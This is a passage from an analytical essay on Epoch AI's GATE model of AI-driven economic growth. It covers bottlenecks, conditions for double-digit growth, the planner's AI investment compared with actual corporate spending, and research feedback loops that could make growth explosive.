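This is GATE's formula for idle workers, with a share of income in place of a share of tasks. Software makes up about 2 percent of GDP, so with an elasticity of 0.3, unlimited free software would raise output by just under 1 percent. Cognitive work, which they put at half of all labour income and a third of GDP, would add 19 percent. (Their draft prints 18, but Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) also gives 19.)

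The 19 percent result depends heavily on what happens to the office workers. The formula leaves the rest of the economy unchanged, as though these workers never worked again. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the same model would give a gain of 48 percent. The actual gain is probably between the two, because some workers may be worse at their new tasks, such as an accountant who becomes an electrician. The calculation also leaves out any additional capital that the higher income would pay for.

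Jones and Tonetti then simulate future growth, with automation also speeding up research. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060. They warn that their numbers are preliminary, and an essay from a few weeks earlier, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), quotes the paper as projecting output just 4 percent higher by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts growth in the fastest scenario at 13 percent by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then, mainly because they think automation will happen earlier than Jones considers.

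Even if weak links put a ceiling on output, it can grow rapidly for decades if the ceiling is high. Suppose that 5 percent of tasks, including the care of people with dementia, always need a person. With an elasticity of 0.3, automating the other 95 percent would multiply output by 16 if everyone moved into the remaining work, which is nearly 10 percent growth a year over three decades. If the displaced workers stayed idle, output would rise only 2.3-fold, or less than 3 percent a year. Rapid growth therefore depends on how fast automation spreads and on whether people can move to the work that is left.

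### Five conditions for double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Moll and Imas consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a year a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years than anything above 10 percent. They expect the explosion in AI capabilities to continue, and they accept that a textbook growth model can produce explosive growth from innocuous-looking settings.

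They recommend thinking about output levels before growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year, which most people would already find remarkable. At 16.6 percent a year, it becomes 10 times as large in 15 years and 100 times in 30. Under the formula for mobile workers and fixed capital, output doubles when about 34 percent of human tasks are automated at GATE's elasticity, or 53 percent at an elasticity of 0.3. A tenfold increase requires automating 75 and 92 percent, respectively. Comparing levels is a useful check on intuition, but surprise at a large number is not evidence that it is wrong.

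Moll and a partner have also bet $240,000 against $60,000 that US output per person will not rise by 15 percent or more within any single year by the end of 2033 (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). At those odds, they would profit on average as long as the chance of such a year is below 20 percent. The bet is therefore a weaker statement than the article's claim that growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely over a longer period.

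Moll and Imas name five conditions that all have to hold for double-digit growth:

- Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
- Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

The condition about speed is the hardest to meet. With capital fixed and displaced workers moving freely, growth of 10 percent a year requires AI to take over about 6 percent of the remaining human tasks each year at GATE's elasticity, or 10 percent at an elasticity of 0.3. That is three to six times the postwar rate that Jones and Tonetti estimate. Conversable Economist adds that organisations and political institutions have to change too, and expects changes of this size to take a few decades. But no earlier technology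 could learn new tasks through a software update, so the postwar rate is a weak guide to how fast AI could take over tasks.

The condition about buyers and investment matters less for GATE than for the real world, because GATE's planner makes all spending decisions and cannot leave goods unsold. In a market economy where most people lost their wages, goods might go unsold unless owners of capital or governments spent the money instead. If Jones is right about weak links, cyber incidents are more dangerous, because damage to one essential part of the economy harms all the others.

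Automated research is probably not necessary for very fast growth. GATE produces such growth without it, because the economy can buy more digital workers. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) likewise lists the rapid expansion of an AI workforce and the one-off jump in output from quick automation as separate drivers of growth. The paper isn't independent of GATE, since Erdil and Besiroglu both worked at Epoch AI, which developed GATE, but its reasoning is standard growth theory. Without automated research, very fast growth depends more on the other conditions, above all the speed of automation.

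### Goods whose prices collapse

The condition about spending comes from how statisticians calculate real GDP growth. They average the growth in each good's quantity, weighted by what people currently spend on it. If AI makes a good so cheap that total spending on it falls, the good's weight falls too, however much of it people consume.

A hypothetical economy spends half its income on a good that AI produces and half on personal care. Output of the AI good grows by 50 percent a year and output of care by 2 percent, so GDP initially grows by 26 percent. If consumers' elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, the AI good's share of spending falls to 13 percent after five years and 2 percent after ten. GDP growth falls to 8 percent and then 3 percent, although output of the AI good still grows by 50 percent a year. With an elasticity of 2, the AI good's share would rise instead, and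 GDP growth would reach 37 percent after five years.

AI may already be an example. A study quoted in Import AI's *AI oversight is difficult* estimates that the US AI sector produced about $250 billion of output in 2025, less than 1 percent of the economy. Quality-adjusted output grew by roughly 2,600 percent a year, but revenue grew only moderately because unit prices fell.

The falling weight is accurate, because people use a nearly free good until one more unit is worth almost nothing to them, and the price reflects this. GATE's task composite represents largely the same effect. In both cases, growth comes to depend on whatever has not become abundant. It would therefore be double counting to run GATE with strong bottlenecks and then reduce its growth figures again because spending shifts to goods that AI can't make. A further reduction is justified only if consumers substitute between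 goods less readily than GATE assumes producers substitute between tasks.

GDP misses most of the benefit of a new product because the product enters the statistics at the price people first pay for it. Trammell (2026) takes this kind of problem further in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*. According to Anson Ho's summary, Trammell argues that technological development could accelerate by many orders of magnitude without much change in real GDP growth. Moll and Imas also think that GDP may not fully capture the welfare gains from AI.

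Both sides could therefore be partly right. Measured growth could stay in single digits, as Moll and Imas expect, while AI does most of today's work and people live very differently. GATE cannot represent this outcome because its economy produces only one good and has no new products. Its growth rates are thus not forecasts of what statistical agencies would report.

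## The social planner: how much the model invests in AI and what growth follows

How fast AI takes over tasks depends on how much the world spends on AI. In GATE, the social planner chooses that amount. Under the default settings, the planner invests about a quarter of world output in AI in the first year, roughly sixty times what companies actually spent.

### What the planner maximizes

Every year the planner divides output among consumption, computing hardware, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. The planner also decides how much effective compute goes to training and how much to inference. The goal is to make total welfare as large as possible, where

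total welfare = sum over all years t of e^(−(β − g)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η)

Here c is consumption per person, g is population growth, β is the discount rate and η is relative risk aversion.

The first factor gives later years less weight. With β at 5 percent and population growth at 0.25 percent, the weight falls by 4.75 percent a year. Welfare in ten years counts 62 percent as much as welfare today, and welfare in thirty years counts 24 percent as much.

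The second factor converts consumption into welfare. With η at 1.45, an extra dollar is worth 37 percent as much to people whose consumption has doubled, and less than 4 percent as much after a tenfold rise. η also determines how much risk the planner will take. At this value, the planner would accept an even chance of doubling consumption or losing up to 41 percent of it.

Epoch AI based η on a review of 2,735 estimates of how readily people postpone consumption when returns rise. The American average corresponds to about 1.7. Epoch AI chose a lower value because people in richer countries seem more willing to postpone, and the simulated world gets rich quickly. (*GATE* gives 1.45 in a table and 1.5 in the explanation.)

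Together, β and η determine the return that an investment must earn before the planner will give up consumption for it:

required return = β + η × growth of consumption per person

The planner requires a return on investment of 7.9 percent when consumption grows by 2 percent a year, and 34 percent when it grows by 20 percent, because people who will soon be much richer have little reason to save. Real interest rates should move in a similar way, so they offer a separate test of such models.

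Epoch AI took its default of 5 percent from the rates of 3 to 7 percent that developed countries use to discount future consumption, but GATE applies the rate to welfare. Under the formula above, β would have to be about 2 percent to discount consumption at 5 percent when growth is 2 percent. The default planner is therefore more impatient than its sources suggest, and correcting the rate would raise AI investment further.

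A computer has to search for the best plan because no formula gives it. The program simulates 160 years with five free choices in each, or 800 numbers in total. It starts from a guess, repeatedly adjusts all the numbers to raise welfare, and reports the first 80 years. A search like this can stop at a plan that is better than all similar plans but isn't the best one. The paper's appendix contains a drafting reminder to describe any safeguard against this, and Epoch AI warns in the documentation that some results may contain optimization errors.

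### Why the money comes so early

By default the planner knows exactly how much compute each task needs and that AI will eventually do every task. It therefore starts building in the first year, when AI still produces little. Starting early also reduces the steep cost of rapid expansion by spreading purchases over more years. Real investors wait for evidence, since a company that has seen AI do a tenth of all work can't be sure AI will do the rest.

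Potlogea and Ho attribute the size of the investment to the value of full automation. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and fully automated production would capture much of that. If full automation is ten years away and worth $50 trillion a year, getting it one year sooner is worth roughly $30 trillion today at a discount rate of 5 percent. Spending $25 trillion to do so would therefore be worthwhile.

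That calculation leaves out how the planner's required return rises with growth. If consumption grew by 20 percent a year throughout, the same $50 trillion would be worth less than $3 trillion today. The planner still invests heavily because automation in GATE replaces today's wages and also lets output grow far beyond its present size.

*GATE* puts world saving at about 27 percent of output. Under the model's settings, the world needs almost all of that, about $29 trillion a year, just to replace worn-out ordinary capital. It therefore isn't obvious where a quarter of world output to invest in AI could come from. According to Epoch AI's March 2025 announcement of *GATE*, the simulated economy moves substantial resources from ordinary capital to chip factories and data centres.

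In GATE, moving investment from ordinary capital to AI reduces output only slightly. If the world built no ordinary capital for a year, the stock would shrink by 6.5 percent and output by about 2.3 percent. The model's economy produces a single good that can become either a house or a chip, so the only obstacle to the switch is the adjustment cost. In practice, the switch would mean a year without new houses, roads or power stations except those that serve AI, and builders and machine makers would have to learn other work.

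### The default results

In the default simulation, AI investment in 2025 is about $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output, and world output grows by 23 percent in 2027. The announcement gave a lower investment figure, nearly $20 trillion a year or 20 percent of output, and called that figure unrealistic.

| Settings | AI investment in the first year | Growth of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 24 percent of output | Can exceed 20 percent a year with 30 percent of tasks automated, and 30 percent a year with 50 to 70 percent automated |
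| Research spillovers that investors do not capture | Almost the same | Not reported |
| Spillovers and uncertainty | About 15 percent of output | Not reported |
| Spillovers, uncertainty and immobile workers | Not reported | 12 percent a year with 40 percent of tasks automated, and above 30 percent around full automation |

The shares of tasks in the table are those that AI is able to do, whether or not it does them.

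Fast growth appears under a wide range of settings. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin tried the online version for a podcast episode, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025). When Fradkin lowered the FLOP gap from 55 to 40 percent of the distance to full automation, the surge in growth moved from 2027 to 2028. Benzell chose the highest training requirement the website allows, 10^41 FLOP, and still got 10 percent growth in 2030. He objected that a planning tool should allow for a future in which growth doesn't take off.

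Part of the reason is that the default planner always knows that the investment will succeed. GATE's optional settings relax this.

### What the add-ons change

Epoch AI wrote three add-ons to make the results less extreme. Potlogea and Ho used all of them in an alternative simulation.

The model can represent research spillovers, the benefits that go to competitors and customers instead of the firm that paid for the research. A planner who ignored them would do too little research. The user sets a "wedge", and the planner plans as though research spending were smaller by that factor. With a wedge of 10, initial investment barely changes, so Potlogea and Ho conclude that spillovers cannot fully explain low investment in the real world.

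The test is weaker than it looks because research spending enters GATE with an exponent of only 0.14. Dividing that spending by a wedge of 10 lowers the expected gain from an extra research dollar by just 28 percent. For the planner to expect only a tenth of the true gain, the wedge would have to be about 14 million. The equation in the paper lacks a factor of one over the wedge, so as printed, a larger wedge would raise the expected gain. The wedge also doesn't apply to spending on chips, although a company that buys chips to train a better model may capture little of that benefit too.

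Another add-on makes the planner unsure how far automation can go. Potlogea and Ho set a 50 percent chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30 percent of tasks, and a 50 percent chance that it will do all of them. Once AI passes 30 percent of tasks, the planner knows that the pessimistic case was wrong and invests accordingly. Together with the research wedge, this uncertainty lowers initial investment from 24 to about 15 percent of output, which is still more than $16 trillion.

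In this simulation the pessimism is always mistaken, because the true path is the most optimistic one on the list. The result shows how pessimism affects investment, but not what happens if it is correct. A user can simulate that case by capping automation below 100 percent. According to the documentation, growth up to the cap generally looks much the same, as long as the cap is high enough.

The remaining add-on keeps workers from changing tasks, which makes bottlenecks much tighter. With all three add-ons, output grows by 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks. Potlogea and Ho compare this to the fastest growth East Asian economies reached in the twentieth century. The world as a whole has never grown that fast. They left the add-ons out of the default model because they did not want to force a particular outcome.

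### What companies have actually spent

A few American companies account for most AI investment. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) compiles these companies' capital spending from their filings. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $150 billion in 2022, $219 billion in 2024 and $360 billion in 2025. By June 2026, forecasts for that year came to $690 billion. The plans that Fortune listed in October, in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026), add up to as much as $740 billion. Some of this spending is on things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

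Including Oracle, xAI and four smaller data-centre companies, total spending in 2025 was about $420 billion. The default planner spends about sixty times as much. If spending doubled every year from its 2026 level, it would reach the planner's level of $25 trillion in about 2031. Wachter and Wachter expect slower growth, of about 44 percent in 2027, for the four larger companies and Oracle.

GATE's planner shifts investment away from ordinary capital, and there are signs of a similar shift among US companies. The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* compares US public companies that are positive about AI with the rest. Since early 2024, the AI-positive group has accounted for all the growth in capital spending, while investment by the others has fallen slightly. This fits GATE's prediction, but the others may have cut back for reasons unrelated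 to AI.

AI investment has had a small effect on output so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent if the accompanying stock market boom is included. Most of the spending goes to imports, and Furman sees no large productivity gains yet.

Investors have also become less confident. The PHLX index of chip stocks fell by a quarter in October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St. (*Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...*). Reuters (*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*) attributed the early November sell-off to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and how the US midterm elections might affect data-centre construction.

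Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, describes an economy in which investors are temporarily too optimistic and overpay for AI companies, which finances a building boom. If prices correct late enough, the economy keeps a larger capital stock and higher wages; otherwise it falls back to where it started. Falling share prices therefore do not prove that companies have built too much. For AI, less of the capital may last than this suggests, since at GATE's rate of wear only about a sixth of today's chips would still work after five years.

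### Comparing dollars with chips

The sixtyfold gap in spending is a poor guide to how much computing each side gets, because GATE steeply penalizes rapid expansion and starts from a very small stock of chips. If all $25 trillion went to chips, the adjustment-cost formula would yield about 5.5 × 10^28 FLOP a year of new computing, equivalent to 1.7 million H100s at more than $14 million each. In reality an H100 costs around $30,000, and by Epoch AI's counts the world's stock grew by about 10 million H100 equivalents in 2025.

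The same formula can be applied to the actual growth in computing capacity in 2025. The world's stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold that year, from a capacity of 1.4 × 10^29 FLOP a year. Including replacements, this required new chips with 2.6 times the initial capacity. At GATE's frictionless price, these would cost $364 billion, close to what companies actually spent. The formula multiplies that price by 71, to about $26 trillion, so by GATE's accounting the world invested roughly as much as the planner recommends.

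This agreement is partly a coincidence, and it doesn't show that the planner's choice is right. With a realistic stock and realistic prices, computing would be far cheaper, and the planner would probably buy much more of it than the world has. But the agreement does mean that the $25 trillion is not a good measure of how far companies fall short, since much of that figure consists of penalties for building quickly that real buyers have not had to pay.

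Some penalty exists. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a New York Fed blog, reports that demand from AI has raised input prices over the past two years and that the increases are now reaching consumer electronics. But these increases are far smaller than a factor of 71.

### Is the world investing too little?

Potlogea and Ho think their results should move people somewhat toward the view that current AI investment is too low, although they add that this must be weighed against the harm AI may do. They cannot identify the main cause of the gap. Besides spillovers and uncertainty, they suggest that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits, may not know what robots for physical work will cost, or may find it hard to imagine such a different future. They also accept that investors may see flaws in GATE that its builders missed.

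There is a theoretical reason to expect underinvestment in AI. When an AI company improves its model, it attracts customers from rivals. The company gains these sales mostly at others' expense, which encourages too much investment. But customers also keep some of the benefits the company creates, which encourages too little. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares these two effects in an economic model where customers can also choose a freely available AI system. In that model, the direct effect always favours underinvestment, and overinvestment can arise only if companies charge unusually high margins or respond strategically to one another.

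Strategic responses are hard to rule out in AI. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, points out that companies may overinvest when they expect one winner to take most of the market, because being ahead gives them a stronger claim to future monopoly profits. He also doubts that the world does too little AI research, since companies ignore the risks they impose on others.

Wachter and Wachter do without a planner. They start from what companies invest in AI and calculate how productive it must become for the last dollar to break even, whereas GATE assumes what AI will be able to do and calculates how much to invest. The companies' plans through 2027 imply that productivity in the AI sector rises about 2.7-fold, which alone adds 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030. If more increases of the same size follow, the gain could be as large as 58 points.

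Even 58 points would average only about 12 percent a year over four years, half of GATE's figure for 2027. So investors appear to expect much more growth than Acemoglu forecasts but much less than GATE's default. This inference assumes that companies invest the amount that maximizes their own profit. The implied growth is too high if rivalry makes them overspend, and too low if society gains much more than they can charge for.

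### A planner in place of competing firms

Economists often use a planner to avoid modeling markets. Golub notes that markets would produce the planner's solution if they were sufficiently complete and the benefits of research did not spill over. The *GATE* paper says more cautiously that the planner's solution may be a reasonable forecast if the key markets are competitive. It also acknowledges that a planner cannot show how a few dominant companies might hold back or rush out new systems.

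One difference is that the planner pays for a single training run, while competing companies each pay for their own. To account for this duplication, Benzell would divide GATE's training compute by five, for five leading laboratories, but thinks this might delay progress by only about a year. At GATE's trend of five orders of magnitude a decade, a factor of five (0.7 orders of magnitude) takes 1.4 years, which is close to Benzell's guess.

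Benzell's larger objection is to how GATE models saving. The model has one typical household, whose income keeps rising whether it comes from wages or from machines. In reality, automation would move income from workers to the owners of capital, and future investment would depend on how much those owners save. In Caballero's model they save more as they get richer, which would support investment. But people who expect AI to make them rich could spend more now. Governments also affect saving through deficits and public projects. Benzell therefore asked Epoch AI, while it was developing GATE, to let users set the saving rate.

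Fradkin was less troubled by the assumption of a typical household, which is common in macroeconomics. Fradkin also guessed that companies' inability to capture the benefits of their research matters more than any race between them.

### Growth of 23 percent in 2027

Potlogea and Ho think the default growth figure for 2027 is extremely unlikely to prove correct. Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of growth above 20 percent that year at about one in a thousand, both before and after they studied the paper.

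Their more serious argument is that world output includes hand mining in Africa, cleaning in India and everything else people do for pay, which would have to grow by 23 percent on average. Benzell argued that even if AI could immediately do all mental work, only about a quarter of jobs could be automated without new equipment, and nearly all of those would have to be automated within two years. Robots for the rest would take far longer to build. Fradkin added that companies usually spend years reorganizing around a new technology before output rises.

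These objections are convincing for 2027, but they mostly concern speed and have little bearing on growth in the 2030s or 2040s, after companies have had time to build robots and reorganize. Potlogea and Ho defend only a longer-term claim, that it is hard to justify being nearly certain either that explosive growth will happen this century or that it is impossible.

GATE's growth figure for 2027 assumes that the planner has been investing since January 2025, so it is also not an independent test of the model. Growth above 20 percent requires automating roughly 30 percent of tasks, which would take a training run of 10^29.4 effective FLOP even with the largest inference bonus. With sixfold software progress a year, a run of 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026 amounts to only 10^27.6 effective FLOP. Since the assumed training has not taken place, GATE's equations no longer predict 23 percent growth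 for 2027.

A version of the model with Benzell's adjustable saving rate would help show which part of the model is wrong. Epoch AI could enter actual company spending and chip prices for 2025 and 2026 and see how much automation and growth the other equations predict. If those predictions matched what happened, the planner would be the likely source of the discrepancy. If they were still far too high, the source would be the assumptions about what computing can do.

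## Research feedback: when growth becomes explosive

GATE's planner pays for research on chips and software, but AI systems do none of that research. If they did, better AI would help produce even better AI, and progress could speed up without more spending. Davidson and colleagues recount that the mathematician Irving J. Good predicted in 1966 that machines able to design better machines would cause an "intelligence explosion".

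Three feedback loops could make growth accelerate:

- More output buys more AI labour, which produces more output. GATE includes this loop in full.
- AI does research on software and chips, which makes AI labour cheaper. GATE includes only a weak version, in which higher output pays for more research.
- AI speeds up research in all other fields, which raises general productivity. GATE leaves this out, and the Anthropic Institute's 2026 scenario model gives it only a small effect.

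Ryan, a reviewer of GATE, thought the missing research feedback was a serious flaw. *Comments from Ryan* objects that the model in effect ignores AI that works faster or better than people. Even GATE's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than Ryan's median expectation. Benzell and Fradkin, by contrast, thought GATE's growth figure for 2027 was far too high. Both complaints can be right, because GATE's planner initially invests much more than real companies do, and the model omits research feedback that could speed up growth later.

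Another argument for research feedback comes from economic history. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) reports that annual growth in world output first passed 0.03 percent around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. One explanation is that new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. This loop broke around 1880, when people began to have fewer children as they got richer. AI could restore it, because an economy can use its output to make more AI systems that do research.

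### The condition for runaway progress

Suppose AI does all software research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research input grows in step with software efficiency, S. GATE's equation for software, without its ceiling, then becomes

growth rate of S = g × S^(λ − φ)

Here g is the initial growth rate, λ measures how much extra research helps, and φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Returns to research are λ/φ. If returns exceed one, progress accelerates because each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If they equal one, S grows at a constant rate, and if they are below one, growth fades.

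Epoch AI's figures before it converts research effort into money are 0.4 for λ and 0.32 for φ. That makes returns 1.25 and the exponent 0.08. With initial growth of 0.7 a year, the first doubling takes a little less than a year, and each later doubling takes about 5 percent less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never adds up to more than 1. Efficiency becomes infinite after

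1 / ((λ − φ) × g) = 1 / (0.08 × 0.7) ≈ 18 years

(The 0.7 is a continuous rate, as in the equations in *GATE*. If it instead means 1.7-fold improvement over a year, the time is 24 years.)

Most of the acceleration comes late. After 5 years, software is 61 times as efficient as at the start, compared with 33 times if its growth rate had stayed constant. After 15 years, it is about 9 billion times as efficient, compared with 36,000 times.

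Returns determine whether an explosion happens, but when it happens also depends on the model's other inputs. If λ and φ were both half as large, returns would still be 1.25, but the explosion would take 36 years. If software started out improving sixfold a year, as the benchmark data suggest, the explosion would take 7 years. If returns were 0.95, as they would be with the bias in Davidson's invented example, there would be no explosion.

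### Why GATE's software does not take off

Converting research effort into money lowers GATE's λ from 0.4 to 0.14, so the exponent λ − φ is −0.18. Even if research spending grew in proportion to software efficiency, software's growth rate would fall to 44 percent of its starting value by the time efficiency had risen a hundredfold.

This conversion is reasonable for human researchers, who are scarce and take years to train, but much less reasonable for AI researchers, since a company can run more copies whenever it has the chips. The *GATE* paper notes that a lower λ gives more conservative results. Users can raise returns above one by lowering φ, but the research input is still money, so better software helps research only by raising output.

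GATE's ceiling on software would prevent acceleration even with λ at 0.4. The first tenfold gain would speed up progress by 20 percent through feedback, but the ceiling would slow it by 25 percent. With a fixed stock of chips, growth would therefore decline from the start. The ceiling would have to be at least 5.4 orders of magnitude above the starting level, instead of four, for growth to rise. At eight orders of magnitude, the most GATE allows, growth would peak only 9 percent above its initial rate.

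Under GATE's parameters, automated research could cause a large acceleration in chips but not in software. GATE's φ for hardware is only 0.077, so if AI did all chip research and research input grew in step with hardware efficiency, the growth rate of efficiency would roughly quadruple before the ceiling slowed it down.

### Davidson's takeoff model

An earlier model did include AI that does AI research. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find automation profitable and could make the necessary changes within a year.

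Davidson estimated the FLOP gap between these two points at four orders of magnitude, with anything from one to eight plausible. He then calculated how fast the largest training runs would cross the gap as software improved, chips got cheaper and developers spent more.

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out the model's three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, human labour and effective compute. As training runs grow, AI takes over more tasks in all three areas, and the output of these areas determines how much capital, computing and automation there is in the next period. General productivity follows a preset path, so the model, like GATE, leaves out faster research in other fields.

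Investment follows a rule in which spending on AI rises gradually until AI can automate about 6 percent of cognitive tasks. People then "wake up" to its economic potential, and spending rises faster. GATE has no such threshold because its planner is assumed to know from the start what AI will be worth.

| Calculation in Davidson's report | Years from 20 to 100 percent automation |
|---|---|
| Simple estimate, without the effects of AI automation | 8 |
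| Full model, without the effects of AI automation | 12 |
| Full model, with AI automation | 5 |
| Median of many runs with randomly varied inputs | 3 |

In the full model, AI automation shortens the transition from 12 years to 5. Automated research accounts for only part of this reduction, because AI also raises output, which pays for larger training runs. Across the runs with varied inputs, the median transition takes 3 years, and the middle 80 percent of results range from 0.8 to 12.5 years. Davidson's own estimate has the same median but includes a 10 percent chance of more than 20 years, partly because the model ignores delays in training and deploying AI.

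Davidson also guessed that AI would go from matching human professionals to far surpassing them in less than a year, mainly because it would multiply software research effort more than tenfold. Whether this follows depends on λ. If λ is 0.4, ten times the research effort makes progress only 2.5 times as fast. Software efficiency was doubling about once a year when Davidson wrote, so it would double about every five months. Reaching superintelligence within a year would probably require research effort to rise by much more than tenfold, or a few doublings of efficiency to improve AI's abilities greatly.

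### Feedback across technologies

Advances in software or chips make AI researchers cheaper, which speeds up research in both fields, and higher economic output funds more of these researchers. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model these connections as a network in which progress in one sector raises the productivity of research in others. They find that growth becomes explosive if the combined technological and economic feedback loops are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

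A simplified calculation with GATE's figures shows how the loops add up. Suppose that AI does a share f of the tasks in every sector, and that an extra 1 percent of AI labour raises the total labour input by f percent. With returns of 1.25, software efficiency eventually rises by 1.25 × f percent. Hardware efficiency rises by 5.2 × f percent. Output rises by f percent once capital has adjusted, and so does spending on computers. Together these changes increase AI labour by

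(1.25 + 5.2 + 1) × f = 7.45 × f percent

If this is more than the original 1 percent, the increase feeds on itself. The threshold is therefore 1/7.45, or about 13 percent of tasks.

| Loops at work | Share of tasks AI must do |
|---|---|
| More output buys more AI labour | 100 percent |
| Software research | 80 percent |
| Software research and more output | 44 percent |
| Chip research | 19 percent |
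| All of these | 13 percent |

Davidson and colleagues also arrive at 13 percent when AI automates all sectors equally. The match is partly luck, because their model includes research in the rest of the economy and is calibrated separately. Their inputs are labour's current share of income, the share of tasks AI does in each sector, and estimates of returns to research from two earlier studies.

They find that automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating a task in final goods production. In the simplified calculation, the ratio is about five, or eight if capital does not adjust. The threshold is so low because of hardware research, without which the threshold in the simplified calculation is 44 percent.

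Automation has a disproportionate effect near the threshold because each round of feedback adds to the next. In the simplified calculation, feedback eventually multiplies an initial increase in AI labour by 1/(1 − 7.45 × f), where f is the share of tasks AI does. This multiplier is 1.4 when AI does 4 percent of tasks, 2.5 at 8 percent and 9 at 12 percent. In the model itself, automating 8 percent of tasks is enough to double the long-run growth rate.

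Just above the threshold, output may still take many decades to reach infinity. But in the paper's best-known simulation, where AI does all software research and 5 percent of tasks everywhere else, output becomes infinite within six years.

These results assume that AI can always add to output, however much AI labour there already is. The model combines tasks with an elasticity of substitution of one, which rules out the bottlenecks that Jones and Tonetti emphasise. With a lower elasticity, the same percentage increase in AI labour adds less the more AI labour there is. Suppose AI does half of all tasks and the elasticity is 0.61, as in GATE. If each automated task has ten times as much labour as a human task, a 1 percent increase in AI labour raises the total labour input by 0.18 percent. At a hundred times as much, it adds only 0.05 percent, well below the 0.13 percent needed to keep the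 feedback loop going.

Further automation can make up for this. If AI does 90 percent of tasks, the same hundredfold abundance still leaves an effect of 0.31 percent. Davidson and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The 13 percent figure shows how strong the feedback has to be. In an economy with bottlenecks, keeping it that strong may require AI to do far more than 13 percent of the work, so the figure is a poor guide to when growth will take off.

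### Automating production and automating research

Rapid growth does not require automated research. In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), Trammell and Korinek treat automating production and automating research as separate changes with different effects.

In their simplest case of fully automated production, output is

Y = A × K + B × L

where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and A says how many new machines one machine can build in a year. Even if A never changes, the number of machines grows exponentially, and human labour's share of income falls toward zero. This is the AK growth that GATE produces after full automation.

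If research continues and A rises, growth speeds up. The number of machines might double in one year and triple in the next. This would happen sooner if AI also automated research.

The effects of automating research alone are less certain. People would still do the production work, so output would depend on how much new ideas raised their productivity. Trammell and Korinek find that growth could accelerate if many AI researchers can usefully work at the same time, but that it could also stay bounded. Software could therefore improve explosively without explosive growth in output, at least until the improved AI systems took over production too.

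### Experiments and parallel work

AI research requires experiments as well as researchers, and experiments use chips. According to Ryan, AI companies currently use more computing for research than for training or for useful inference, but GATE has no category for research computing. If experiments contribute a fixed share of research input and the computing available for them stays constant, only the rest of the input grows as software improves. With returns of 1.25, the software loop makes growth explosive only if the experiments' share is below 20 percent.

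More efficient software could also reduce the computing power that experiments need, in which case this limit would disappear. But if the biggest software gains depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, even very capable AI researchers may need more chips to discover them. For a similar reason, software progress cannot become explosive on its own in the model by Whitfill and colleagues.

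Another obstacle is that research takes time even with unlimited staff. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) gives the example of a robot factory trying to raise its productivity. Engineers have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, usually over several rounds, so no number of extra engineers could double productivity in ten minutes. In AI research, some computations have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work, and to share and combine their results.

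Standard growth models include diminishing returns to research effort but still allow arbitrarily fast progress if the effort is large enough. Trammell proposes that effective research input depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers and equipment or the technology for using them in parallel. If that technology improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the standard models' results hold. If it improves somewhat more slowly, an explosion takes longer, and if it improves slowly enough, growth may be faster than today but does not keep accelerating.

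Small changes to the software example from earlier in this section greatly change the result. If each 1 percent gain in software efficiency increases the number of researchers who can usefully work in parallel by only 0.9 percent, the exponent on S falls from 0.08 to 0.04, and the explosion takes 36 years instead of 18. If the increase is 0.8 percent, growth never accelerates.

AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies start with the same knowledge, so they don't need years of training, and they can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain, but doubts it removes the limit. Identical copies also tend to have the same biases, so a hundred of them may contribute less than a few researchers who think differently from one another. Nobody has measured these effects well. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups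 of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and recording the group size at which extra agents stop helping.

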